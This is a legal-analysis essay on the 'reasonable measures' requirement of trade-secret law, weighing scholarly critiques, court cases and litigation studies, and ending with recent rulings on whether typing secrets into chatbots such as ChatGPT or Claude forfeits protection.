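Lemley's evidence comes from places and industries where legal protection was weak. Medieval guilds severely restricted the movement of workers to keep their techniques secret. Robert Sherwood's study of Mexico and Brazil found that companies that could not rely on the courts limited what they disclosed. They might avoid giving work to an outside firm, even one that could do it more efficiently, or hire relatives, whom they expected to be loyal. Makers of breakfast cereals, who cannot patent a new cereal, run their own machine shops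 instead of using specialists. Lemley admits that none of this evidence is perfect and that the cereal example can be used for or against his argument, because those companies had trade-secret law available and apparently did not trust it.

If the benefit of trade-secret law is that it reduces spending on secrecy, it makes little sense to require a minimum level of spending for its own sake. Lemley would still require the information to be secret, because that requirement sorts inventions into the right kind of protection. Anyone who sees a paper clip can copy it, so its inventor needs a patent, but a company can hide a chemical process and would do so at some expense if the law did not protect it. Lemley thinks the owner's efforts should count only as evidence that the information was secret or that the defendant knew it was, and that the UTSA was therefore wrong to make them a separate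 condition. He prefers the Restatements' approach. Under the 1995 version, an owner may not need evidence of specific precautions if the information is clearly valuable and secret.

The choice of rule would decide some cases. Suppose a start-up has a valuable process that has never leaked, but it has no written agreements or locks. An employee then sells the process to a rival, knowing that it is confidential. The start-up could win under Lemley's rule but could lose under the DTSA, because it took no reasonable measures.

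Lemley also criticizes a cost-benefit test much like Posner's. A 1992 note in the Harvard Law Review proposed that courts require firms to invest in precautions until the marginal cost equals the marginal expected loss from misappropriation. Lemley objects that this would use up everything an owner could gain from protecting the secret. If "marginal expected loss" means the loss that each further measure prevents, the objection is mistaken. The company in the example spends $0.2 million on a sign-out log and avoids $1 million in expected losses, so it comes out $0.8 million ahead. It stops spending when the next measure would cost more than the loss it prevents.

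A better objection to the test is that the owner's loss differs from society's loss. When a rival steals a process, the rival gains part of what the owner loses, and customers may gain from lower prices. Security also harms people other than the owner by slowing the spread of useful knowledge. A measure that saves its owner $1 million may therefore be worth much less to society. Theft still causes a social loss, since it weakens the incentive to invent and the thief's effort produces nothing new. But an owner who compares only private costs and benefits will tend to take too many precautions, and a court that makes the same comparison will tend to require too many.

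It is also uncertain whether lawsuits cost less than physical protection. Lemley argues that an owner must pay to protect every secret but sues only over those that someone takes. A survey he cites put the 2007 median cost of taking a large trade-secret case through trial at $1.75 million. But he concedes that one fence can protect many secrets. Rockwell kept all its engineering drawings in one vault, and ten years of litigation against DEV is unlikely to have cost less than securing it.

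In *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets*, Pedraza-Fariña questions whether companies would overspend on secrecy without trade-secret law. In complex fields where knowledge advances quickly and is spread among many firms, new ideas tend to come from informal networks of people who share information across companies. That weakens the argument that trade-secret law prevents excessive secrecy, at least in those fields. It also suggests that a strict precautions rule could do harm there, because employers would have to discourage the conversations that produce new ideas or risk losing legal protection.

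The most radical criticism comes from Robert Bone, who argued in 1998 that there is no convincing reason for a separate body of trade-secret law and that protection should rest mostly on contract. About fifteen years later, he replied to his critics in *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* and remained skeptical. If he is right, the confidentiality agreement is the most important precaution, and courts would seldom need to consider the cost of vaults and guards.

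Lemley replies that contracts do not bind strangers, such as a hacker or a company that knowingly receives a secret from someone who stole it. Bone also objected that trade-secret law encourages secrecy and so slows innovation. Lemley responds that the law reduces secrecy by replacing precautions that owners would otherwise take. That response works for trade-secret law as a whole but not for the reasonable-measures requirement, which makes owners take precautions.

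### Does it filter claims or give notice?

Rowe defends a separate requirement, arguing that it filters out supposed secrets whose value the owner noticed only after someone had taken them. It also separates whether the owner guarded the information from whether the trade already knew it.

The filter is useful because a company angry about an employee's departure can search its files and call almost anything in them a trade secret, but it cannot easily invent a record of having protected the information at the time. The filter works less well against a company that treats everything as confidential. Lemley remarks that any litigator knows of companies that regularly label things secret when they clearly are not.

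Varadarajan (2017) finds the earlier justifications for the requirement unconvincing and offers a more ambitious one in *Trade Secret Precautions, Possession, and Notice*. In property law, taking possession of something can make a person its owner because it notifies others of the claim. Varadarajan argues that secrecy precautions should mainly serve the same purpose, by telling employees and business partners what the company claims as a secret and where the claim ends. People who know the boundaries can change jobs or build on unprotected ideas with less fear of a lawsuit.

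Lemley had already considered and rejected notice as a reason for a separate requirement. Only some precautions give notice, and some defendants know that information is secret whether or not the owner protects it. Lemley thinks a rule about the defendant's knowledge would protect innocent people more directly.

Such a rule protects a company that buys information without reason to suspect its origin. It is less helpful to an engineer who is about to change jobs and needs to know which parts of ten years' experience belong to the old employer. A court would settle that only after a lawsuit, when the engineer has already left. The notice argument is therefore good when applied to employees and partners, but weak when applied to outsiders, because someone who secretly photographs a rival's plant already knows that the rival would object.

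Giving more weight to notice would change the assessment of Rockwell's measures. A vault holding all of a company's engineering drawings does not show an engineer which of them are secret, and neither does a stamp on every drawing. Posner excused the uniform stamp partly because a single policy costs less to run. A judge looking for notice would count the uniform stamp against Rockwell and would take more interest in DEV's complaint that Rockwell had not separated its piece part drawings from its assembly drawings.

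### Does it punish the victim?

Before states adopted the UTSA, defendants who had behaved badly seldom succeeded by criticizing the owner's security. IPWatchdog (2022) describes a judge who compared that argument to a car thief's complaint that the driver had left the keys in the car.

Lemley suspects that the requirement comes from contributory negligence, the doctrine that Rowe wants courts to apply to careless owners. The doctrine looks like a poor fit for theft, because it traditionally gave no defense to someone who caused harm on purpose. Rowe answers that misappropriation is closer to negligence than to an intentional wrong, since the UTSA also covers people who only had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly. That describes a company that buys plans from a suspicious source without asking questions, but not an employee who carries drawings out of the plant.

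Rowe argues more convincingly that owners are usually best placed to control the risk. This is true whether the defendant is a careless buyer or a deliberate thief, and it fits Posner's comparison of costs and benefits.

Even so, it does not explain why a careless owner should lose the whole claim. In Carroll Towing, the careless barge owner lost only part of its compensation. Rowe rejects reducing damages in a similar way for trade secrets because the owner's precautions determine whether a trade secret exists. Rowe reads the UTSA and the DTSA correctly, since a court cannot award even partial damages for the theft of a trade secret that never legally existed.

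## Which measures do courts look for?

Neither the UTSA nor the DTSA specifies which precautions an owner must take. Judges have developed a list case by case: confidentiality agreements, limits on access, labels, locks and passwords, training, and steps to take when an employee leaves or a secret leaks. No measure is required in every case, and courts have repeatedly ruled for owners who left some out.

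Massachusetts courts have described the duty in both strict and lenient terms. ALFA International, a network of law firms, quotes a 1970 decision, J.T. Healy & Son v. James A. Murphy & Sons, under which an owner may have to give "constant warnings" to everyone who knows the secret and get a promise from each of them, preferably in writing. The state's highest court was more lenient in USM v. Marson Fastener (1979), a dispute over a rivet-assembly machine. It considered four things: whether an express agreement restricted disclosure, what precautions the owner took against outsiders, whether employees should have understood from the circumstances that they must not disclose the information, and how much of it the owner had already revealed through patents or sales. The court did not require "heroic measures", a phrase that Greenberg Traurig's *Massachusetts Courts Tie the Very Existence of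 Trade Secrets* repeats in its advice to companies.

Under the USM decision, a company may also get relief against someone who improperly obtains its business information even if the information is not a trade secret, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Trade Secret Laws Massachusetts* (2017). Massachusetts adopted its own version of the UTSA in 2018, which may have narrowed that relief.

### Promises of confidentiality

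Courts usually look first for an NDA with the employees who know the secret. The agreement obliges them to keep the information confidential, so passing it on becomes a breach of confidence. It is also evidence that they knew their employer regarded some of its information as secret.

In Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate v. Mayer, the Fourth Circuit held on November 18, 2025, that confidentiality agreements were enough for a lawsuit to proceed. Sherbrooke insured nursing homes and other businesses belonging to its majority shareholder. It hired a chief technology officer to write software that used medical records to price insurance, and later accused the officer and two minority shareholders of using the software to start a competing insurer. All three had signed employment contracts with confidentiality clauses. The trial judge had dismissed the federal claim because Sherbrooke had not adequately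 alleged reasonable measures.

The Fourth Circuit reversed. It had "no trouble concluding" that the contracts protected the software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Revives Trade Secrets Claim Against Executive, Directors* (2025). But the court reviewed only the complaint, so Sherbrooke must still prove that it took reasonable measures, and a jury might expect more protection for source code than a signed contract.

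Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* contrasts this ruling with Snyder v. Beam Technologies, a Tenth Circuit decision from the same year, which it says demanded multiple layers of protection. The review overstates the difference, because the plaintiff in Snyder had used no label, password or confidentiality agreement.

McGuireWoods reports that the court in Superb Motors found firewalls, usernames and passwords insufficient without NDAs or a formal confidentiality policy. This makes some sense in a dispute with employees, because an employee who has the password also needs to know what they may do with the files.

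Owners also need confidentiality promises from suppliers, customers and partners. The leading example is the Eighth Circuit's *Avidair Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corp.* (2011). Rolls-Royce makes the Model 250 helicopter engine, and repair shops use its technical bulletins to overhaul it. Before 1994, Rolls-Royce's predecessor, Allison, did not tightly control the bulletins. Allison then appointed 25 authorized repair centers, each of which had to agree not to pass the bulletins on and to return them when the relationship ended. It also began printing a notice of its proprietary rights on the bulletins' front page.

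AvidAir, an unauthorized repair shop, obtained later bulletins anyway and argued that they were freely available in the industry. But it had no evidence that Rolls-Royce had given them to anyone not bound by a confidentiality agreement. The court held that the notices and agreements were reasonable efforts. It added that such efforts can still be reasonable when a company misplaces its trust in a partner who breaks a promise.

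Rolls-Royce won this point on summary judgment, so the decision supports owners more strongly than one that merely upholds a jury verdict. The decision also reflects a disagreement between courts over who decides whether a trade secret exists. The Eighth Circuit, applying Indiana and Missouri law, said this is ultimately a question of law for the judge, while the Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law, treats it as ordinarily a question of fact for the jury. The Eighth Circuit's approach may therefore lead to earlier wins for owners with good paperwork and earlier losses for careless ones.

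Agreements with outsiders help only if the owner controls the information. In Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper (2025), the Tenth Circuit ruled against a metals distributor that claimed trade secrets in drawings its customers had given it. The distributor had confidentiality agreements with some of those customers, but, as Greenberg Traurig explains, other companies could still get the drawings directly from the customers.

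A promise of confidentiality can be oral. In the Seventh Circuit case *Learning Curve Toys v. PlayWood Toys* (2003), Robert Clausi and Scott Moore, the only two members of the Canadian toy business PlayWood, had met two representatives of Learning Curve in February 1993. Learning Curve sold Thomas the Tank Engine trains successfully but struggled to sell its wooden track. Clausi and Moore testified that both sides agreed orally to keep the conversation confidential. Clausi then suggested cutting grooves across the track to make it look more realistic and produce a clacking noise. A woodworker cut a sample during the meeting, and PlayWood let the visitors take it without a receipt or written agreement. In December 1994 Moore found Learning Curve's "Clickety-Clack Track" on sale in a shop.

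A jury found for PlayWood, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because PlayWood had not guarded its idea. The Seventh Circuit restored the verdict. Jurors had good reason to believe that Learning Curve had promised confidentiality, because Learning Curve had shown PlayWood its unreleased designs and profit margins at the same meeting. Several of Learning Curve's former business associates also testified that it routinely made oral confidentiality agreements. The court acknowledged that PlayWood's decision to hand over its only prototype had "proved unwise in hindsight".

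The appeals court considered only whether PlayWood's failure to do more was so plain that it had to overturn the verdict, so its decision is not an approval of oral agreements. If the jurors had not believed Clausi and Moore, PlayWood would have had no promise from Learning Curve to rely on. With a written agreement, an owner does not have to persuade a jury that the conversation took place.

### Access, labels and locks

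Giving access only to people who need the information shows that the owner treated it differently from ordinary business records. It also reduces the number of people who could have leaked it, making it easier to trace how a competitor got it.

The Eighth Circuit's *Surgidev Corp. v. Eye Technology, Inc.* (1987) concerned a maker of artificial lenses for cataract patients. About 5,000 ophthalmologists were certified to implant such lenses, but roughly a tenth of them performed 60 to 70 percent of the operations, so knowing which of these surgeons were Surgidev's customers was valuable to a competitor. Several key sales and marketing employees left Surgidev and joined a new rival. The appeals court accepted the trial judge's finding that Surgidev had protected its customer information. The company required employees to sign NDAs, restricted visitors' access to its headquarters, kept customer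 documents in locked files, and distributed the data only to people who needed it.

An NDA binds only the people who sign it, but anyone who picks up a document with a confidentiality label can see that somebody claims it. This mattered in AvidAir because the repair shop got the bulletins from third parties and had no agreement of its own with Rolls-Royce. Under Minnesota's statute, which the Eighth Circuit quoted in that case, a lack of specific notice, such as a label, does not destroy a trade secret if the person who acquired it had reason to know that the owner expected secrecy.

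Guards, fences and locked doors mainly show that outsiders had little chance to see the secret lawfully. They need not be elaborate if few outsiders come near. In *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co Inc* (1974), the Ninth Circuit accepted a finding that K-2's ski factory was remote enough that its loose security had not destroyed secrecy. K-2 sometimes gave tours but did not let employees of competing ski makers see the manufacturing operation. The trial judge also found that visitors could not have discovered the process on a tour.

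Passwords and encryption do the same job for computer files. K-2's excuse would not justify going without them, because an attacker can reach a poorly protected computer from anywhere over the internet.

### Training, departures and records

An engineer who signed a standard NDA may not know which of the employer's methods are secret. Training can explain this and make it harder to claim ignorance later. In Wyeth v. Natural Biologics (2005), a dispute over a process for extracting estrogens for a hormone drug, the trial judge relied on employee training along with physical security, limited access, document control, and oral and written promises of confidentiality. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit repeated that the law does not require absolute secrecy.

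Exit procedures give an employer a last chance to recover documents and remind employees of their duties. In Surgidev, the former employees argued that the company had not warned colleagues leaving for competitors that its customer information was secret. The Eighth Circuit answered that the law requires "only reasonable efforts, not all conceivable efforts". Even if Surgidev had given no such warning, its other measures had made clear to employees that the information was confidential. The court was also reviewing a trial judge's factual findings, which it could reject only if firmly convinced they were mistaken.

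Logs and receipts are more useful for establishing what happened than for preventing a leak. A download log can show which files an employee copied and when, and a receipt can show what an owner gave a business partner. PlayWood won without a receipt for its prototype, but a receipt would have documented the handover. Logging also deters leaks if employees know the company checks the logs.

### What happens after a leak?

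An owner who discovers a leak and does nothing may appear to have abandoned the secret. PlayWood promptly wrote to Learning Curve demanding that it stop. Rolls-Royce sent AvidAir a similar letter in 2002 and later complained to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspected AvidAir's overhaul process in 2003. The letter and complaint made it hard for AvidAir to say it didn't know of Rolls-Royce's claim, and the Eighth Circuit noted that AvidAir had taken documents it knew Rolls-Royce claimed as trade secrets. The court did not, however, rely on these steps when it found Rolls-Royce's secrecy efforts reasonable.

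A successful theft does not prove the owner's measures were inadequate, as the Eighth Circuit also held in AvidAir. If it did, almost every owner with a reason to sue would fail the requirement. Repeated leaks hurt the owner's case more because they suggest a weakness the owner has failed to fix. In Wyeth, the trial judge counted the absence of repeated losses in the company's favor.

Improving security does not restore secrecy to information that has already spread. In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation* (2009), an earlier ruling in the Rolls-Royce dispute, the Western District of Missouri noted that bulletins distributed before late 1994 or early 1995 were not trade secrets because the company had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. The court refused to protect the first ten revisions of the main bulletin but protected Revision 13.

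AvidAir objected that the changes were trivial. The Eighth Circuit replied that the new information's value mattered, not its technical merit. Revision 13 was valuable because a shop had to follow an FAA-approved procedure before it could certify an overhauled engine for service. A company that has been careless can therefore still obtain protection for new information, but it cannot regain protection for what it has already disclosed.

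### When do courts expect less, or more?

Illinois courts expect less of a company with two or three people than of a large one. A small company has less money to spend on security and less to control. On PlayWood's side, only Clausi, Moore and their woodworker knew about the grooved track, so the company had little need for an access list.

Industry custom explains why PlayWood had no written agreement with Learning Curve better than PlayWood's size does. Learning Curve often relied on oral promises, and Clausi and Moore hoped to win a manufacturing contract from it. A newcomer in that position might reasonably hesitate to demand paperwork that the larger company did not normally use. Size does not fully explain the omission, because PlayWood already had a written agreement with its woodworker, which Clausi amended after the meeting to cover what was discussed there.

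Industry custom is useful evidence of what two businesses understood, but it is a weaker excuse when the whole industry is careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an accident-law case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not equipping their boats with radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Hand reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A trade-secret owner that neglected a cheap and effective safeguard could face the same objection, even if all its competitors neglected it too.

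On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a jury verdict for the owner of a fudge recipe in Warman v. Local Yokels Fudge. ArentFox Schiff's *For the Love of Chocolate* says that he had several secrecy measures in place and had licensed the recipe to his then-wife on condition that she keep it secret. She disclosed it to another fudge company. On appeal, the defendants challenged only whether secrecy gave the recipe economic value, so the decision, which is not binding precedent, gives little guidance on how much security a small business needs.

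The value of the secret matters too. Posner's reasoning in Rockwell implies that a larger expected loss justifies spending more to prevent it. But a court should consider what the owner could have expected the secret to be worth at the time, not what it later proved to be worth. Clausi developed the grooved track in less than half an hour for less than a dollar, and Learning Curve had sold $20 million worth of track by early 2000. It would be unfair to judge PlayWood's precautions in 1993 by those later sales.

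Owners may also share a secret in confidence when the work requires it, as Rockwell did with its vendors. PlayWood needed a woodworker to make its prototype, and Rolls-Royce had to give its bulletins to repair shops.

### Which measures go with winning?

These cases show that courts can excuse a missing precaution, but not which precautions matter most. David Almeling and four colleagues tried to measure this in two studies for the Gonzaga Law Review. They read published decisions, recorded features of each case and looked for statistical associations with the outcome. *O'Melveny's David Almeling and Colleagues Publish New Article Analyzing Federal Trade Secret Litigation* (Todd, 2010) summarizes the federal study. *New Article on Trade Secret Litigation in State Courts Released* (Seyfarth Shaw, 2011) summarizes the state study, and *Just the Stats, Please, Round II* (Epstein Becker Green)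 gives the state study's exact figure for defendants the owner already knew.

| | Federal study (2010) | State study (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Federal courts | State appeals courts |
| Period | 1950–2008 | 1995–2009 |
| Decisions read | 1,500 | 2,077 |
| Decisions coded in detail | 394 | 358 |
| Features recorded | 28 | 17 |
| Defendant was an employee or business partner | More than 85% | 93% |

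Both studies found that only confidentiality agreements with employees and those with third parties had a statistically significant association with a ruling that the owner's precautions were reasonable. Summaries of the state study differ on the rest of the ranking. Littler, an employment law firm, also ranks employee agreements first but places physical protections and computer safeguards above agreements with third parties.

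An owner can still lose the case after a court finds its measures reasonable. In the state study, owners won 41% of appeals. They won 42% when they sued employees and 34% when they sued business partners.

The association between NDAs and favorable rulings appears in both studies, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but it does not prove that an NDA causes a court to rule for the owner. A company that gets every employee to sign one may also have better locks, better records and better lawyers. The researchers also had to rely on what judges chose to write. A judge who has decided that the measures were reasonable will tend to list the evidence for it, so opinions that favor the owner may mention NDAs more often.

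A measure can also be important without showing any association. Suppose 95% of owners in a sample of 394 cases used passwords. Only about 20 owners would lack them, which may be too few to detect a difference. Passwords would then look unimportant even if almost every court expected them.

The defendants were also mostly people the owner knew and could have asked to sign an agreement. The results therefore provide little evidence about protection against a hacker or a stranger with a camera. They do not measure how well each precaution prevents theft either, because the researchers studied only lawsuits, which leave out the companies whose secrets stayed safe.

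Newer data cover filings and outcomes but not which precautions the owners used. Claimants filed a record 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, 20% more than in 2024, according to CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026). In LexisNexis' *Trend Report* (2024), claimants won 18% of the 890 cases with DTSA claims that ended in 2023. Most of those wins were consent judgments, which the parties agree to, and only 3% of the 890 cases ended in a trial victory for the claimant. Studies of judicial opinions miss most settled disputes, including those in which the owner accepted less because its security was weak.

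Winston & Strawn's *'Reasonable Measures' For Protecting Trade Secrets* comes closest to measuring how often poor precautions defeat a claim. It found that courts dismissed claims for lack of reasonable measures in 11% of disputed trade-secret cases filed from 2009 through 2018. The figure excludes owners who settled cheaply or never sued because they knew their security was poor, so it doesn't measure the risk for every careless company.

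## Which lapses lose the case?

Owners who lose on this requirement have usually given the secret to someone who never promised to keep it confidential. Several also had poor locks or careless filing, but judges have been more willing to forgive those lapses.

### Sharing without a promise

Fail-Safe v. A.O. Smith, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 2012, is a plain example. Fail-Safe had developed a way to stop swimming-pool pumps from trapping bathers against the drain. It discussed the technology with A.O. Smith, a maker of pump motors, hoping to develop a product together. During the talks Fail-Safe signed agreements to protect A.O. Smith's confidential information, but it never asked for one to protect its own information or said that information was secret. A.O. Smith later sold motors with a similar safety feature. The court upheld summary judgment against Fail-Safe because it had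 taken no precautions at all.

PlayWood, the toy company, also had no written promise of confidentiality, but it had evidence of an oral one, while Fail-Safe had neither. Fail-Safe's omission was harder to excuse because it had signed agreements for A.O. Smith's benefit and so knew how to ask for such a promise itself.

Good technical security did not help the owner in the Second Circuit's *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022). Turret Labs had written Dock EnRoll, a program for scheduling air-cargo shipments and paying the fees. The company gave Lufthansa's American cargo business an exclusive license and the right to decide who could log in. According to the complaint, CargoSprint posed as a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges shipments for others) to get in, then copied the program. Turret Labs pointed out that its servers were in monitored cages inside a restricted data center and that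 users needed passwords approved by Lufthansa. The trial judge dismissed the third version of Turret Labs' complaint, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

The appeals judges called the secured servers "largely irrelevant", because Lufthansa could let people view the program and reproduce what they saw. Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any other user had to keep the program confidential, or that Lufthansa could admit only forwarders who were bound to secrecy. Turret Labs also hinted in its complaint that CargoSprint had reached the program's inner workings by hacking, but did not explain how any of its own precautions might have prevented that.

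The order has no precedential effect. The Second Circuit later gave further guidance on the definition of a trade secret, on November 3, 2026, according to *Second Circuit Clarifies DTSA Pleading Standards* (Toren, 2026).

In Turret Labs, the Second Circuit relied partly on Farmers Edge v. Farmobile (2020), in which the Eighth Circuit upheld summary judgment for a farm-data company founded by a rival's former employees. The owner of the claimed secrets had shared them with a third party "who had no obligation to keep it confidential", and had no other policies for protecting them. The Turret Labs order also cites the case of a plaintiff named Mason, who claimed that software his employer used was his own trade secret. He had no non-disclosure or license agreement, and his employment contract did not say that the software belonged to him.

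These owners lost without a trial. Posner wanted juries to decide whether an owner's precautions were reasonable, because the costs and benefits of a precaution are hard to estimate. But a written promise of confidentiality costs almost nothing, so a jury has little to decide when an owner hands over a valuable secret without one.

A company can share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection. In Life Spine v. Aegis Spine (2021), the Seventh Circuit held that a company did not lose its secrets by disclosing them to distributors, because the distributors had signed confidentiality agreements. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar measures in InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings (2020), where a software company encrypted its source code and made its licensees agree to confidentiality.

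### When the defendant did promise

A confidentiality agreement with the defendant may not protect an owner who has shared the information carelessly with others. In Tax Track v. New Investor World (2007), the defendant had signed an agreement covering a financial plan, and Tax Track sued it for breach of contract. But Tax Track had given a written account of the plan to hundreds of people, many of whom had signed no such agreement. The Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law, upheld summary judgment for the defendant because it would enforce a confidentiality agreement only if the information was actually confidential and the owner had made reasonable efforts to keep it so.

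The same court applied that rule in nClosures v. Block (2014). nClosures designed metal cases for tablet computers. Block, which manufactured them, signed a confidentiality agreement at the start and later released its own tablet case. nClosures had not asked others with access to the designs to sign agreements. It also had not marked the drawings confidential, locked them away or limited access to the computer files. nClosures also lost on summary judgment, despite its agreement with Block.

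Anyone who has not promised confidentiality may lawfully pass the information on, so the number of such people matters. If each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one of ten people will is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. With a hundred people, it is about 63%. An owner who has told a hundred such people can hardly say that it has kept control of the secret, even if nobody has talked yet.

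Still, the rule is severe when applied to a contract. Block promised confidentiality in return for the designs, and nClosures's carelessness with other people did not make that promise harder to keep. The better defense of the rule is that a business should not have to treat information as confidential after the trade has learned it. That reason would justify asking whether the designs had actually become known, which is a narrower question than whether nClosures had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

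### Trusting employees too much

In 2006, Kevin Barker became vice president of sales at Yellowfin, a maker of expensive fishing boats. The company gave him an employment agreement with confidentiality clauses, but he never signed it. As Judge Tjoflat recounted in *Yellowfin Yachts, Inc. v. Barker Boatworks, LLC* (2018), Barker left in 2014 to start a competing company. On his last day he downloaded hundreds of files, including customers' purchasing histories.

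Yellowfin kept its customer information behind passwords and gave only 5 percent of employees access, according to Quimbee's *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks*, a case summary for law students. But it encouraged Barker to keep customer information on his own phone and laptop without telling him to secure it. It did not mark the information confidential, and when he left it did not ask him to return or delete anything. The Eleventh Circuit upheld summary judgment against Yellowfin.

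Yellowfin was probably worse off with an unsigned agreement than if it had never drafted one. A company that has not thought about confidentiality can at least argue that everyone understood the information was private. Yellowfin had asked Barker for an explicit promise, failed to get it, and gave him the information anyway.

Letting employees work on their own devices does not necessarily lose the case. If Barker had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Yellowfin had required a password on his laptop and checked it when he left, the company would still have controlled the files in the sense that matters to a court. Yellowfin's mistake was to move the information outside its own security without adding other safeguards.

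Some owners take almost no measures to protect their secrets. In Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote (2019), a federal judge in Chicago refused a preliminary injunction to a seller of grinding wheels whose former president had taken business files to a competitor. The company had no confidentiality agreements with its employees, no policy on confidential information, no training and no labels. When the president left, it did not ask whether he had kept any of its data. It did use ordinary computer passwords, but a business would use those whether or not it had secrets, and they could not make up for the missing measures. At that stage the judge had to decide only whether the company was likely to win, but it had so little evidence of secrecy measures that a full trial would probably not have helped it.

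Electro-Craft v. Controlled Motion (1983) was an early case under the UTSA. Electro-Craft made small precision motors, and a former employee had founded a rival. The trial judge ruled for Electro-Craft, but the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed. The court distinguished security, which keeps outsiders from discovering information, from confidentiality, which is how an owner signals to employees and business partners that they must not disclose it.

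Electro-Craft's physical security was lax. Its main plant had seven unlocked entrances, it had stopped requiring badges, and it threw away old drawings without destroying them. The court said this alone would not have defeated the claim, because there was little sign of industrial espionage in the motor business. Confidentiality mattered more, since employees often left to build similar motors for someone else, and Electro-Craft had done very little to maintain it. Some employees had signed agreements, but the company had never told them what it considered secret. It sent unmarked drawings to customers and suppliers, and it held open houses where the public could watch its manufacturing.

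### Policies on paper

An employer may have a written policy but be unable to show that anyone followed it. On February 16, 2026, in *Associated Professional Educators of Louisiana v. EDU20/20, L.L.C.*, the Fifth Circuit ruled against A+PEL, a Louisiana teachers' organization. Its deputy director, Miranda Britt, had secretly worked for a competing training company she had helped to found. A+PEL relied on its employee handbook, which made everything employees learned at work "strictly confidential". But Judge Douglas noted that the handbook was marked "Proposed for January 2013 Adoption" and that Britt did not recall having seen it.

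A+PEL claimed a trade secret in its course for teachers who mentor trainees, but it gave the course materials to participants who had no duty to keep them confidential. That disclosure was enough to uphold summary judgment on the course, even if every employee had signed the handbook, so the court did not need to decide whether the handbook bound Britt.

A+PEL also claimed a client list as a trade secret and said it kept the list in a locked office and on a password-protected storage service. The claim failed despite these precautions because A+PEL never produced the list. Its third claim, over a member database, failed because A+PEL had not shown that the information in it was hard to obtain through public-records requests. Judge Oldham agreed with the outcome but would have accepted the list and the database as trade secrets. He saw no evidence that the defendants had misappropriated them.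 The opinion is unpublished, so its value as a precedent is limited.

Vague testimony can lose a case, just as an unadopted handbook can. Jenner & Block's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment on Trade Secret Claims* (2026) reports that the metals distributor in Double Eagle v. Hooper offered sworn statements that lacked specifics about how it had safeguarded its information. A judge cannot assess a claim like "we protect our confidential data" without knowing who had access and what they had agreed to.

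Failure to enforce a rule does not always lose the case. Rockwell let vendors keep drawings they had agreed to return and won its appeal anyway, but it had a business reason for doing so, and the vendors still owed it confidentiality. Courts have less reason to excuse an employer that never tells its staff about a rule, because the rule has not affected anyone's behavior. An unannounced rule may even count against the employer, as evidence that it recognized the risk and knew of an inexpensive way to address it.

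### One disclosure to the world

If an owner publishes a secret, its other precautions no longer matter. IP Update's *Patent disclosure erases trade secret protection* describes a Federal Circuit ruling on technical information that was already in public patents. The information was generally known as a matter of law, so the plaintiffs could not claim it as a trade secret. They also claimed a list of surgical instruments, but they had emailed it to the defendants without marking it confidential or asking them to promise to keep it secret.

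An owner can make the same mistake while suing to protect a secret. WorldVue revealed information about its claimed trade secrets in open court, without a protective order limiting who could see or use it. The court dismissed its case. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that WorldVue may also have lost protection for what it revealed, since courts are unlikely to regard putting a secret in the public record as a reasonable effort to keep it. WilmerHale's bulletin on decisions from September 2026 also covers the consequences of revealing alleged secrets publicly.

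These disclosures differ from the missing identity check that the Eleventh Circuit excused in Compulife. Someone could exploit an unchecked email by lying, but honest customers and competitors still could not see the database. Once a patent office publishes a process, anyone may read it and use what they learn, subject only to the patent. The information then meets neither part of the federal definition, because it is generally known and its owner has stopped trying to keep it secret.

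### Typing secrets into a chatbot

Most disclosures to a chatbot fall between these two situations, since the provider receives the information but the public does not. A federal judge in the Northern District of California considered such a disclosure in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc.* on January 5, 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, alleged that she had developed "protocols and frameworks" in conversations with ChatGPT and that OpenAI had turned them into commercial features. She said, for example, that she had got ChatGPT to remember information across conversations.

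The judge held that the plaintiff's claimed trade secrets did not qualify because she had disclosed them to OpenAI by using ChatGPT. The order quotes Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, a 1984 Supreme Court case about pesticide data, for the rule that an owner who discloses a secret to someone with no duty to protect it loses the property right.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output. The judge answered that owning information does not make it secret. She also argued that the terms were an unfair contract she had no power to negotiate, but the judge thought this irrelevant to whether she had taken reasonable measures. The judge's answer is sound on this point, because even if a court struck down OpenAI's permission to use her material, Trinidad would still have to show what obliged OpenAI to keep it confidential.

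The decision is weak authority for harder cases. The judge found the allegations highly improbable, noted that other courts had dismissed the plaintiff's similar suits against AI companies as frivolous, and refused to let her amend the complaint. No lawyer had argued that OpenAI owed her a duty of confidentiality.

A second ruling, United States v. Heppner, concerned attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. According to IPWatchdog, the FBI had seized about thirty-one documents recording a criminal defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Judge Rakoff held that the conversations were not confidential, in part because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and to disclose data to third parties. The reasoning is relevant to trade-secret owners but applies only partly, because a company can share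 a trade secret with any contractor who agrees to protect it, whereas privilege depends on a relationship with a lawyer.

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reads Trinidad to mean that merely using an AI tool to create something valuable can undermine its protection. That warning is fair for consumer accounts whose terms impose no duty on the provider, but too broad for a company that runs a model on its own computers, or whose provider has agreed by contract not to disclose the company's data or train on it. IPWatchdog compares such a contract to an NDA with a consultant. It says the contract could count as a reasonable measure but probably would not be enough alone, and that courts would also ask who had access and what training those people had received.

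Providers may keep some business data to detect abuse, and a defendant could cite this as a weakness. The objection does not seem strong if the provider must keep the data confidential. Rockwell's vendors kept entire engineering drawings under a duty of confidentiality.

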